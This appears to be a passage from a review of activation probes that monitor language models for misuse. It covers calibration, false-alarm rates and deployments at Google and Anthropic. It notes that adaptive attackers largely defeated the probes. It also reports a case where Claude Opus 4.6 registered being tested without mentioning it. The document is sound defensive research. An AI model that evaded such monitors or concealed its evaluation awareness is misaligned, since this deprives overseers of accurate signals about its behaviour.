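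Measuring such low false-alarm rates takes many harmless prompts. If a probe raises no false alarms on n prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). Zero false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts would only show that the rate on similar prompts is probably below 1.2%. Showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 prompts with no false alarms.

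A probe's scores are calibrated if they match how often the outcome occurs. If a probe gives each of 200 requests a 0.3 chance of a harmful answer, about 60 of them should get one. If only 20 do, the scores overstate the risk, even though they may rank the requests perfectly. One way to check calibration is to fit a logistic regression that predicts the outcomes from the log-odds of the scores. A well-calibrated probe has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. A probe with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0 is overconfident, because a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of only 0.75.

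A probe will also become miscalibrated if harmful answers become more or less common than they were in training. Suppose half of the training answers were harmful, but only 1% are in ordinary use. If nothing else changes, a score of 0.5 then means about a 1% chance that the answer is harmful. The developer can correct for this with recent, representative data, but the probe's scores may not show that a correction is needed. Luo and colleagues cite a case in which safety classifiers fell from an AUROC of 0.85 to chance while their average confidence fell by only 14%.

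Cutoffs need a separate test on new data, too, as the results across languages showed.

### How developers use probes now

Google uses probes to look for misuse in public versions of Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers monitor requests because they don't consider refusal training robust enough to stop misuse by itself. Their claim is therefore about recognising harmful requests, which doesn't require the probes to predict refusal.

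Their validation follows several of the steps above. They set cutoffs on one distribution of prompts and tested on others, including long documents, conversations with several turns and jailbreaks that the probes had not seen in training. Existing probes did badly on long inputs, where averaging over all the tokens can hide a short harmful passage. A new design that uses the highest token score worked better. They also tried a cascade that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. Less than 10% of prompts went to the language model, and the cascade still missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone, though the error bars are wide. None of these methods did much to stop attackers who adapted to the probes.

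*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement tested at Anthropic, in which a linear probe screens every exchange and a stronger combination of classifiers examines the ones it flags. The probe reads the answer as well as the request, so it can react to harmful content as the model writes it. The researchers ran the system on real traffic without letting it affect users, and it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Wrongful blocks would therefore affect at most 0.05% of that traffic, but this figure doesn't measure missed attacks. For those, the researchers relied on more than 1,700 hours of human attempts to break the system.

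Label quality is still a problem in newer work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses labels from a language model and leaves unlabelled pieces of text out of the evaluation. If those pieces tend to be the ambiguous ones, the reported results will be better than the probes' performance in use. Whether the probes work on other deployed systems is also unknown.

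Developers also want to learn more from activations than a harmfulness score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

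The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI safety body, warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Anthropic is nevertheless putting more work into monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their text may reveal less about what they are doing. Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on methods for turning activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.
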